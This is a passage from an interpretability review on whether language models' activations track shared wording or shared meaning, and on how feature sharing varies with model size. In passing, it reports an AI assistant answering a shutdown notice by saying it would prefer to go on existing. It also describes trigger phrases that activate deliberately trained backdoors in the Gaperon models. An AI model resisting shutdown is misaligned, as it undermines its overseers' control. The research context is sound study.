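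Another experiment by Rizwan and colleagues comes closer to separating shared wording from shared meaning. For each of 500 news articles, they had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. They scored this text and the article's real summary with BERTScore, a common automatic measure that compares activations token by token. The unrelated text scored at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. With BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, it did so in 20%. The unrelated texts were designed to share no content with the article, so shared meaning is a much less likely explanation for their high scores than it is for those of the captions.

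Wording also affected how far edits to a model spread. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the facts stored in Llama-3-8B, then tested it on facts that should have stayed the same. The most likely next token changed for 57% of prompts worded like the edited ones and for 49% of prompts worded differently. The edits therefore disturbed much else in the model even when the wording differed, and similar wording added a smaller effect.

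### The mid-depth valley

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the success rate with averaged activations often dipped at about 40 to 60% of the network's depth and then recovered. Rizwan and colleagues call this region a valley, and they found it in other measurements too. A linear classifier was least able to recover the input token from its activation there. On MTEB, a standard collection of tests for text representations, performance also dipped for classification, pair classification, retrieval and graded similarity. It stayed flat for reranking search results and mostly rose with depth for clustering.

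Wording misleads the comparison most where the words are hardest to recover. This can happen because two sentences with nearly the same tokens in the same order go through nearly the same computation, so their activations can stay close even when no classifier can read the tokens from them.

Other studies have found that the middle layers are the best place to look for meaning. In *DeepSeek-V3*, paraphrase similarity was highest in the central layers (see the previous section). *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several models on 32 MTEB tasks. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the final layer by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) found that linear classifiers trained on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models did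 best at 50 to 70% of the depth, inside the valley or just after it.

Part of the conflict comes from what each study compares. Skean and colleagues compare the best layer with the final one, and Rizwan and colleagues agree that the final layer is often not the best, but the two groups disagree about which layer is. The paraphrase test on DeepSeek-V3 had no distractors, so a layer could score well on it and still fail on triplets. If an anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its paraphrase, 0.9 with a distractor and 0.2 with other sentences, the paraphrase is much closer to the anchor than the other sentences are, but the distractor is closer still.

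The models differ as well. Rizwan and colleagues found the valley in Gemma 3, which was also the exception in the study by Acevedo and colleagues because its paraphrase similarity dipped. The two studies may not conflict for that model.

Differences in how researchers read a layer could explain more of it. Odonnat and colleagues found that the ordinary activation at 60% depth was between 1.1 points worse and 1.3 points better than the one at the final layer. The rescaled version that enters the MLP was 2.0 to 3.5 points better. Someone who looked only at ordinary activations would have seen little advantage in the middle of the model.

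Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, found that which layer works best depends strongly on pooling, the method used to combine many token activations into one vector. Across 25 mostly small models, the best layer came early in 61% of runs that averaged the tokens and late in 67% of runs that used a special summary token. Most of these models process text in both directions, so the exact depths may not carry over to current chat models.

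Neither of these explains why Rizwan and colleagues saw a dip in classification where Odonnat and colleagues saw a peak, since both averaged the tokens and trained linear classifiers. But Rizwan and colleagues used three English datasets, while Odonnat and colleagues used 24 tasks in 31 languages, which may favour the middle layers because representations are most alike across languages there. Odonnat and colleagues also left out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, before averaging, while the formula Rizwan and colleagues give includes every token. A start marker can have a very large activation in the middle layers, and including it would make the averages for all texts more alike. Repeating the triplet test without the marker would show whether this causes part of the valley.

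The valley also coincides with low prompt entropy, which means that the token activations within one text spread over few directions. This is compatible with the peak in intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found in the middle layers, because their measure describes variation across a large collection of texts. Different texts can vary in many ways while the tokens within each text become more alike.

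Single words show a hint of the same pattern. In LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio fell to 0.26 at layer 10, rose to 0.48 at layer 20 and fell to 0.26 again by the last layer. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that word meaning in a 32-layer Llama-2 model was clearest around layers 6 to 8. That is a similar relative depth to the first low point. In Pythia-12B the ratio rises only slightly, and later in the network, so the pattern may not hold across models.

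### Information specific to a word in one role

The designs so far treat wording and meaning as separate amounts. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested whether a word's activation really splits into independent parts. They used grammatical class instead of meaning, because many English words, such as "walk", are both nouns and verbs. For each word i and class c, they averaged the activations over many sentences and wrote the average as

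M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what all uses of word i share, and β(c) is what all words in class c share. The remainder, γ(i, c), is the interaction, which is specific to word i in class c.

Suppose, for example, that each word is represented by a single number, with "walk" at 5 as a noun and 9 as a verb, and "run" at 1 as both. The overall average is 4. "Walk" averages 7, so its word part is 3. Verbs average 5, so the verb part is 1. Adding these parts to the overall average gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1.

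Houghton and colleagues applied this to 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and to 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. They used six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. To keep chance variation out of the interaction, they estimated each part from two separate halves of the sentences and counted only what the halves had in common. In the last layer, the differences between these averages divided as follows:

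| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

The word accounted for by far the largest share of the variation in the averaged activations, in line with Ait Hou and Hwa's result. But averaging removes most of the effect of the particular sentence. In single activations, the word accounted for only 19 to 38% of the variation, and the context accounted for 56 to 72%.

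The interaction was almost absent at the input and grew through the layers. After removing the word part and the direction common to the whole class, Houghton and colleagues could still use the interaction to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90 to 94% accuracy (chance is 50%) in the two largest models. For subjects and objects, accuracy was 80 to 84%.

Differences in the preceding words explain little of this interaction. A linear prediction from the previous token's activation accounted for only 8 to 21% of it in the last layer. Some of the interaction may come from the design of neural networks. When Houghton and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on an artificial language that had no interaction, they still detected an interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, far below the shares in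 the language models.

The word and class parts were nearly at right angles, with less than 1% of the word part lying along the class direction. The interaction overlapped with both. For nouns and verbs, 11 to 24% of it lay in the directions spanned by the other two parts, several times the share expected by chance. Subtracting a word's average activation therefore leaves some word-specific information mixed in with the abstract part. "Abstract" here refers to grammar, and word senses may not divide up in the same proportions.

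The safest evidence that two texts share meaning is that their similarity is higher than that of a pair with the same wording but different meanings. Three of the four models in Wu and colleagues' swapped-names test meet this standard. Ait Hou and Hwa's averages for single words do not meet it at any layer, and on the sentence triplets, later layers meet it more often than middle ones. A high raw similarity between paraphrases in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning unless the researchers controlled for wording.

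## Whether larger models share more features between related inputs

Several studies have found that larger models share more features between related texts than smaller ones do, but no study has varied a model's size while holding its training and feature dictionary constant. Two 2026 studies that compared models within one family found little difference between sizes.

### Relying less on shared words

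The older evidence concerns how models behave. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested how much models rely on shared words when they compare two texts. They took BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each in a "base" version and a "large" version with about three times as many parameters, and fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a particular task).

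One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the test pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" does imply "The banker saw the actor", so a model that merely matches words gets this pair right. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", and matching words gives the wrong answer. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair shows how much a model depends on matching:

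| Model | One pass through the training data: matching helps | One pass: matching misleads | Six passes: matching helps | Six passes: matching misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 97.3% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT large | 91.1% | 27.6% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa base | 99.4% | 9.7% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa large | 99.8% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

After one pass, the gap was 90 percentage points in RoBERTa base and 18 in RoBERTa large. On an ordinary test of the same task, the two models differed by only 2 points.

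Training for longer had a similar effect to using a larger model. RoBERTa base did nearly as well on the misleading pairs after six training passes as RoBERTa large did after one. A small gap in accuracy between the easy and misleading pairs does not always mean that a model performs well. BERT base's gap shrank to 18.5 points partly because it got worse at the easy pairs, and its overall accuracy of about 53% was close to guessing.

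Size helped less for recognising paraphrases. After six passes, the gap was 68 points for RoBERTa base and 71 for RoBERTa large. Bandel and colleagues think the advantage of large models starts before fine-tuning, because the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were 15 to 33% better at predicting unlikely sentences but only 4 to 8% better with likely ones.

Better answers do not show that a model's activations depend less on wording. Ait Hou and Hwa measured the effect of wording on neurons and still found it in a model with 70 billion parameters.

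### Which training texts influence an answer

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, compared models with up to 52 billion parameters by asking which training texts had most affected an answer. Retraining a model once for every text would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model instead:

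1. Choose a prompt and an answer. For every parameter, calculate how a tiny increase would change the log-probability of the answer. These numbers form a vector called a gradient, g_answer.
2. Calculate the gradient for a training text in the same way. This vector, g_text, is the direction in which extra training on the text would push the parameters.
3. Adjust g_text for the curvature of the training loss, because parameters move less in directions where the loss rises steeply.
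4. Take the dot product of the two vectors.

influence ≈ g_answer · (H⁻¹ g_text)

H is the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. A positive result means that more training on the text would make the answer more likely. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it.

In their best-known example, a user says it is time to shut down an AI assistant, which replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of tokens with this exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and another about an Israeli coalition government.

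For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts shared few tokens with the exchange. One was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer does not want its crew to leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert. They shared the exchange's theme of wanting to stay or to go on living. Grosse and colleagues also found influence between texts in different languages.

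Influence is not the same as overlap between activations, but the two are connected. Let a₁ be the activation that enters an MLP weight matrix at a token of one text, and let e₁ be the error signal that training sends back to that matrix. The gradient for the matrix at this token is the product of every entry of a₁ with every entry of e₁. For a token of another text, with a₂ and e₂, the dot product of the two gradients is

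(a₁ · a₂)(e₁ · e₂)

before the adjustment for curvature. Influence therefore depends partly on how similar the activations are. The larger model might have had more similar activations for texts with a common theme, but its error signals might also have been more alike, and the influence score does not separate these two possibilities.

Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data and calculated influence only through the MLPs. They found that influence fell almost to zero when key phrases came in the opposite order, so these models still depended heavily on the form of a text.

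### The same paragraphs in three languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares feature overlap in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a smaller model whose size it did not disclose. The researchers used Claude to translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph, they listed every feature active anywhere in it. They then calculated the intersection over union of these lists for each pair of languages at each layer, and did the same for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

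The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. In both models, overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The increase was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs. The languages in each pair use different writing systems, so shared spelling probably doesn't explain the increase, although names and numbers can still match.

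The baseline is essential because the test counts a feature even if it is active on only one token. If a feature is active on a random 2% of tokens, it has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of appearing in a 100-token paragraph, so it will appear in both of two unrelated paragraphs about 75% of the time. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports this problem near the top of Qwen3-32B, where the measured sharing between translations was about the same as between randomly matched texts, which indicates that the shared concepts were always active.

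Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two may differ in many ways besides size. For example, if the smaller model had learned little Chinese, it would have had few features for the meaning of a Chinese paragraph, and so few to share with English. The comparison would then mainly reflect how much Chinese each model had learned.

### Two phrases that switch the language

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied two inputs that have similar effects in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Gaperon's developers deliberately trained in some harmless backdoors, which are special responses to rare phrases. The model continues an English prompt in French if the prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German if it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

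For models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer. They looked for features that were active on the last token of one of these phrases but not on ordinary translation requests or other training text. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the proportion of the feature's activations that fell on the phrase, and R is the proportion of the phrase's occurrences on which the feature was active. They kept features with an F1 of at least 0.8 and compared the French and German sets within each layer.

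The 1B model had no shared features in any of the 10 layers eligible for comparison. The 8B model had shared features in 13 of 27 eligible layers, with a mean intersection over union of 0.370. Many of its layers still had features for only one of the two phrases.

Both models in this comparison belong to one family, so it is more controlled than Anthropic's in that respect. The meaning of the shared features is less clear. Both phrases are odd strings of mock Latin, and the comparison texts included no others like them. A feature for strange Latin at the end of an English prompt could therefore pass the test for both phrases, even if it had nothing to do with switching languages.

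The strict threshold may also exaggerate the difference between the models. If a feature in the 1B model scored 0.85 for French and 0.75 for German, it would count as unshared. A third size might have shown whether the increase continues, but the autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained on a 24B model did not work reliably.

### More sharing at the same size

Sharing can also grow without an increase in model size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, tested 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on texts in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German.

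Chen and colleagues use "neuron" for any single row or column of a model's weight matrices, which is a broader meaning than a hidden unit of an MLP. They count a neuron as related to a language if setting it to zero consistently changes the model's output vector by more than a fixed amount on texts in that language. A neuron is shared if it is related to all six languages. Their measure is

shared neuron ratio = number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language

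The name "exclusive" is misleading here because it covers every neuron related to at least one of the six languages but not to all of them. A neuron related to five languages counts as exclusive in each of them. The ratio can therefore rise because neurons related to five languages become related to the sixth.

Shared and exclusive neurons each made up only about 0.3% of the total. Within groups of similar size, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose with each generation. It also rose with scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the groups contain only three models, and two unrelated measures would rank three models in the same order one time in six. But the rise appeared in several groups, and the general pattern also held across the three families.

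In newer models with better multilingual scores, a shared neuron was also more important relative to an exclusive one. Chen and colleagues measured this by removing neurons of each kind and comparing how much worse the model predicted text.

If two models are about the same size but one shares more features between related inputs, parameter count cannot explain the difference. Changes in training data or methods are more likely causes, and they could also contribute when a larger model is better trained than the small one it is compared with.

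### Comparisons within model families

The widest range of sizes in one family comes from Karne, who tested Gemma 3 at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, with a fixed conversion between them, so Karne could change the alphabet and nothing else. In the 27B model, the intersection over union averaged over all layers was:

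| Pair of texts | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| the same Serbian sentence in two alphabets | 0.73 |
| an English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

The 1B and 12B models showed the same general pattern. Changing the alphabet had the smallest effect, and English sentences overlapped with Russian paraphrases far more than with unrelated sentences. Languages therefore already shared substantial features at 1 billion parameters. The baselines were nearly identical at all three sizes. Karne presents these results as evidence that the pattern is robust to scale and does not claim that overlap grows with model size.

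Karne used dictionaries of 16,384 features for all three models. This keeps dictionary size constant, but a dictionary of fixed size may describe a larger model more coarsely. Related inputs share coarse features more easily, like the general finance feature in the invented lending example. When Karne used a dictionary 16 times as large on the 27B model, overlap fell throughout. Scores for larger models could therefore be lower if the dictionary grew with the model.

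*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents sparse autoencoders for the Qwen models, offers some evidence that sharing increases with model size. It identified features that were active more often on toxic English texts than on clean ones, then used them to detect toxic texts in other languages. Detection was better and more consistent in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. It worked well for Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and worst for Amharic. This is an indirect measure of sharing, because a detector can also improve by raising fewer false alarms on clean text.

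Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, found that two sizes of Qwen were much alike and that different families were not. They gave five models the same school maths problems in six languages and kept only problems that a model solved in all six. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer they studied. It kept the 128 strongest features at each token, and they measured the fraction φ of these 128 that was active in both languages. Since 128φ features are active in both and 256 − 128φ are active in either, this converts to

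IoU = φ / (2 − φ)

| Model | Shared fraction φ | Equivalent intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers | 0.06–0.08, rising to 0.33–0.45 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.77–0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.02–0.03 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1–17% | 0.01–0.09 |

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture affects feature sharing more than scale does. The differences between model families are much larger than the difference between the two Qwen models, but the families also have different training data, so architecture may not be the reason. The two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, are also too close in size to rule out an increase in sharing over a wider range of sizes.

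Part of the contrast may come from how much data the autoencoders were trained on. Llama's had about 46,000 activations each on average and Qwen3-4B's about 390,000, partly because Llama solved fewer of the problems in all six languages. Gemma's very high figure could include features that are active on nearly all maths text, since φ has no baseline for unrelated problems.

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, with an extra term that rewards similar features for the same problem in different languages. Using it raised the shared fraction to between 16 and 69% in Qwen and between 9 and 39% in Phi, although the models were unchanged.

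Very small models may lack the shared middle stage. Harrasse and colleagues did not find it in their 4-layer models, and they take this as a sign that it requires a minimum size. But those models were also shallower than the 12-layer models that did have the stage, and they were trained on translated children's stories instead of web text, so depth or training data could also explain the absence.

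*Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), an older study, covered more models with a looser measure. It tested ten models and six languages by fitting a linear map from the vectors for concepts in one language to the vectors for the same concepts in another. The fit was very good in larger models. But a linear map can match vectors that have no features in common. If a model represented English concepts in one set of dimensions and French concepts in another, with the same arrangement, a map could convert one into the other perfectly even though the cosine similarity of every matching pair was 0. So a better fit shows that the languages arrange concepts more similarly, but not necessarily that they share features.

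### Separating size from data and dictionaries

More training data can make models' representations more alike, even when each model has learned only one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared such models, trained on between 5 and 1,000 megabytes of text, and found that those trained on more text arranged translated sentences more similarly. The comparison was between models, so it doesn't measure feature overlap within one model, but it shows how a difference in training data could look like an effect of model size.

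To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same text and vary the amount at each size. The Pythia models come close to this. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order, with versions saved throughout training. Their training text is mostly English, so paraphrases with misleading distractors would be better test inputs than translations.

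Dictionary quality is hard to match across models. Qian and Scherrer found that, at the layers they studied, public autoencoders reconstructed 90 to 96% of the activation in Gemma, 45 to 73% in Qwen and 26 to 55% in Llama. Features missing from a dictionary can't count towards the overlap. Karne measured a mean overlap between the two Serbian alphabets of 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B. The gap could reflect model size, model family or dictionary quality. Comparing whole activations avoids dictionaries, but some similarity scores rise simply because the vectors are wider.

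The evidence that larger models share more features is strongest for small models, where comparisons by Antoun and colleagues and in *Qwen-Scope* both show more sharing in an 8B model than in one with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker at larger sizes. Karne reports no clear increase up to 27 billion parameters, and Acevedo and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for paraphrases in Qwen2-7B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic's result suggests that sharing increases with size, but we can't tell over what range without knowing the size of the smaller model. A larger model probably shares more features between languages than a much smaller one, but part of that difference is likely to come from better training, and there is no reliable estimate of how much sharing a given increase in size would add.

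## Why a network would reuse features for related inputs

Sharing features between related inputs might save capacity, or it might follow from next-token prediction, which pushes the model to give similar activations to texts with similar continuations. Some overlap may also come from a shortage of dimensions rather than related meaning. These explanations predict different effects of model size and training text, and researchers have tested some of these predictions by training small models.

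### Saving capacity

Suppose a model has to learn 100 facts about each of 100 concepts in three languages, and each fact links one concept to another. Storing every fact separately in each language takes 100 × 100 × 3 = 30,000 associations. The model could instead convert each word into a code for its concept, store each fact once as a link between codes, and convert the answer back into a word. That takes 300 mappings from words to codes, 10,000 facts and 300 mappings from codes to words, for a total of 10,600 associations. The model could then also answer a question in French after learning the fact in English.

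With C concepts, F facts per concept and L languages, the two totals are

separate: C × F × L

shared: C × F + 2 × C × L

Sharing features takes fewer associations when F, the number of facts the model learns about each concept, is greater than 2L / (L − 1), where L is the number of languages. For three languages, this threshold is 3. If a model learned only two facts about each concept, sharing would not reduce the number of associations.

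Most comparisons that found a difference between model sizes found more sharing in the larger model. If saving capacity were the reason for sharing, we would expect the opposite, because small models have less capacity.

One reply is that the conversion itself takes layers and training examples. The illustration counts one association per word, but real texts refer to a concept in many ways, and many words have several meanings, so a model has to learn to recognise each concept in all its forms. A small model may know too little about each concept for this to be worthwhile. The same applies to a language with little training text. Adding a fourth language to the shared scheme requires 200 mappings, while storing that language's facts separately takes 100 associations for every fact per concept, so sharing saves nothing until the model learns more than two facts per concept in that language.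 If this reply is right, sharing should grow with the amount a model knows about each concept, even if its size stays the same.

Another reply is that "sharing" can mean using one feature for related but different things, or using one feature for different expressions of the same thing. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many types of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific types. The small networks therefore did more of the first kind of sharing, which fits the economy argument. The second kind, such as recognising that "car" and "voiture" mean the same thing, probably needs more computation. An overlap score includes both kinds, so a larger model could lose one and gain the other.

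### Texts with similar continuations

The second explanation starts from the way a language model learns. Each token v in the vocabulary has an output vector u_v. If h is the final activation, the model gives v the probability

p_v = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training lowers the loss −log p_y, where y is the token that actually came next. The change in h that lowers this loss fastest is in the direction

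u_y − Σ_v p_v u_v

This is the output vector of the correct token minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

"Paris" comes next after both "The capital of France is" and "France is governed from", so training pushes both final activations towards the output vector for "Paris". If the two contexts have the same continuations in the same proportions, the pushes stop only when both activations give the same predictions. The error signal also travels back through the earlier layers, which use the same weights for both texts, so an adjustment made for one can help with the other. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument. In its analysis, contexts with the same set of next tokens end up with the same representation in a suitable subspace, and tests on synthetic and small real datasets agreed.

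The argument is incomplete because long contexts almost never occur twice. Each usually has only one next token in the training data, so two contexts with similar meanings may share no continuation. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that under existing theory, similar meanings should not then produce similar representations. If every context has one correct label (here, the next token) and all labels are equally common, a network that trains for long enough should represent all contexts with the same label at one point, with the points for different labels equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse.

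Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of the 800 examples had a unique ID, a colour such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct answer was one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. As labels, RED_CIRCLE was no closer to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR.

Transformers of various widths and depths nevertheless grouped the examples by colour and shape early in training. For each pair of examples, Zhao and colleagues compared the similarity of the final-layer activations with the number of shared attributes, and for some models the correlation was close to 1. Shared wording can't explain a correlation this high. Some red examples contain exactly the same colour word, but the comparison also treats "dark red" and "light red" as the same attribute. Later in training, the grouping faded and the labels moved towards equal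 separation. The other two languages, which had sentence-like templates and nested structures, showed the same general pattern.

The largest models grouped inputs by meaning most strongly at their peaks, so a shortage of space did not cause the grouping. This adds to the difficulty with the economy argument, which explains shared features as a way to save room.

A much simpler model, with one vector per input word and no attention, behaved in the same way. In that model, examples containing "dark red" push that word's vector towards the output vectors for all the red labels, whatever the shape. "Light red" receives the same average push, so the two words become similar even though they never occur together. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first training step favours the arrangement by meaning, while the best possible final solution has equally separated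 labels. The arrangement by meaning finally collapsed only when the model included a step that rescales every activation to length 1.

These networks were trained on the same examples up to 10,000 times, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Language models might therefore stop in the early stage, but Zhao and colleagues leave that question open. They also note that the first few words of a text recur with different continuations, which might help establish similarities that models then use for longer contexts. In their models, grouping by meaning could remain visible in earlier and middle layers after it had weakened at the end of the network.

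### When the text keeps languages apart

Translations are a harder case for this explanation, because an English text and its French translation mostly have different next tokens. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, tested what makes a model share facts between languages. They trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. The two artificial "languages" were sets of sentence templates with no words in common, although names, cities and years were written the same way in both. Some facts appeared in both languages. The rest appeared in only one, and Blum and colleagues tested the models on them in the other.

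All the models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities. Every model therefore had enough capacity to store its facts, but many did not form a shared version of them, so saving capacity is not enough to explain why networks share features.

Blum and colleagues measured how similar the activations for a fact were across languages, relative to their similarity within a language. This score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that transferred badly had gone through a stage early in training when activations grouped by language instead of by fact.

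Blum and colleagues found two properties of the data that encouraged this separation. The first was how well the language predicted the answer. If Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, recognising Spanish improves the model's guesses before it has learned any facts about individual people. To test this, they added the same new facts in two ways, one that evened out how often each answer appeared across the languages and one that made the imbalance worse. Transfer was better in the balanced version, even when no fact appeared in both languages.

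The second property was how easily the model could recognise the language. Models that read single characters transferred best when both languages were in lower case, and less well when one was in capitals. Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, did not improve transfer.

Vocabulary size is another reason why larger models need not share more features across languages. Blum and colleagues observe that larger models often have larger vocabularies, which make languages easier to tell apart. But the answers in their experiment were spelled the same in both languages, so the model always had some identical next tokens to connect the languages. Their results do not establish how languages come to share features when the answers also differ.

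### Features that occur together

The text also affects the angles between feature directions. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, correlated features sometimes merged into one. These cases are exceptions to the standard account of superposition, in which overlap between directions only adds noise.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with real word frequencies. They took passages from Wikipedia and recorded which of 10,000 common words each one contained. A small network had to compress this list into far fewer dimensions and then recover it. If f_j is 1 when word j is present and 0 when it is absent, and w_j is the word's direction, the recovered value for word i is

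ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

The first term is the word's own signal, the sum is interference from other words, and b_i is a learned offset.

Interference between words can help if they tend to occur together. Suppose "Christmas" has a signal of 0.6 and an offset of −0.3, and receives 0.4 from "December" and 0.3 from "snow". When all three words are present, the result for "Christmas" is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, which is correct. "December" alone gives only 0.1 for "Christmas", and "snow" alone gives 0. But "Christmas" without the other words gives only 0.3, so how well the network recovers it depends on which other words are present.

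The trained networks did this with words about the Beatles. They recovered "Beatles" and the band members' surnames reasonably well in real passages, but hardly at all when a word was the only input. Context improved the result for 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". The months of the year formed a circle because January appears more often with December and February than with August.

With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by topic or type. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, as the economy argument predicts, but returned when Prieto and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Keeping every word nearly separate requires a total squared weight of about one per word, or 10,000 here. Using the main correlations instead requires about one per dimension, or 200 in the smallest of these networks. Weight decay can therefore favour similar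 directions for related words even in a network with plenty of dimensions. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so this economy in weights could persist as models grow.

Co-occurrence explains some kinds of relatedness better than others. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, but "December" and "décembre" seldom do, and a writer who uses one synonym may not use the other. Co-occurrence therefore gives little reason for translations to share a direction, but they might share one because similar text follows them.

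Some similarities between representations arise without any correlation in the input. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. The network still arranged its representations of the cities like a map, and a linear readout recovered the positions of cities that weren't used to fit it. Keeping only the directions in the representations that encoded coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%. Nearby cities had similar representations because the network used their coordinates to calculate the answer.

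### Overlap without a common meaning

Superposition can also make unrelated inputs overlap, but if feature directions were random, the overlap would be too small to explain large cosine similarities. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. Two texts that each had 50 equally strong features, none of them shared, would typically have a cosine of about the same size. A network could still place particular unrelated features close together, and a count of shared active neurons would include any neuron that served both.

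Several checks could separate such accidents from related meaning. Accidental overlaps should mostly change if the same model is retrained from a different random start. They should also shrink as the network gets wider, but that check isn't enough alone, because the months in Prieto and colleagues' networks moved towards right angles too. Text statistics can also help. Elhage and colleagues found that features which tend not to occur together were more likely to share dimensions when dimensions were scarce, since such features seldom interfere in practice. So if two concepts rarely appear together and are followed by different text, a direction they share is a good candidate for superposition.

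Sparse autoencoders, which are used to measure feature sharing, can make related inputs appear to share less than they do. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points around a circle, which is a single two-dimensional feature. The autoencoders split it into many narrow segments with similar decoder vectors. Two nearby points could then activate different dictionary entries, which lowers their intersection over union even though the underlying feature is the same. The autoencoders did not split the feature this way when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues could not determine how often the problem affects real models.

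### What neurons contribute

Recent work on neurons suggests that many apparently accidental overlaps have a reason. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Judging a neuron by this output can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by the texts that activate it.

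Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a prompt about a password-cracking program and to another about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron contributes "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts when judged by their output, but this example also shows that two inputs can share a feature only because they share a next word.

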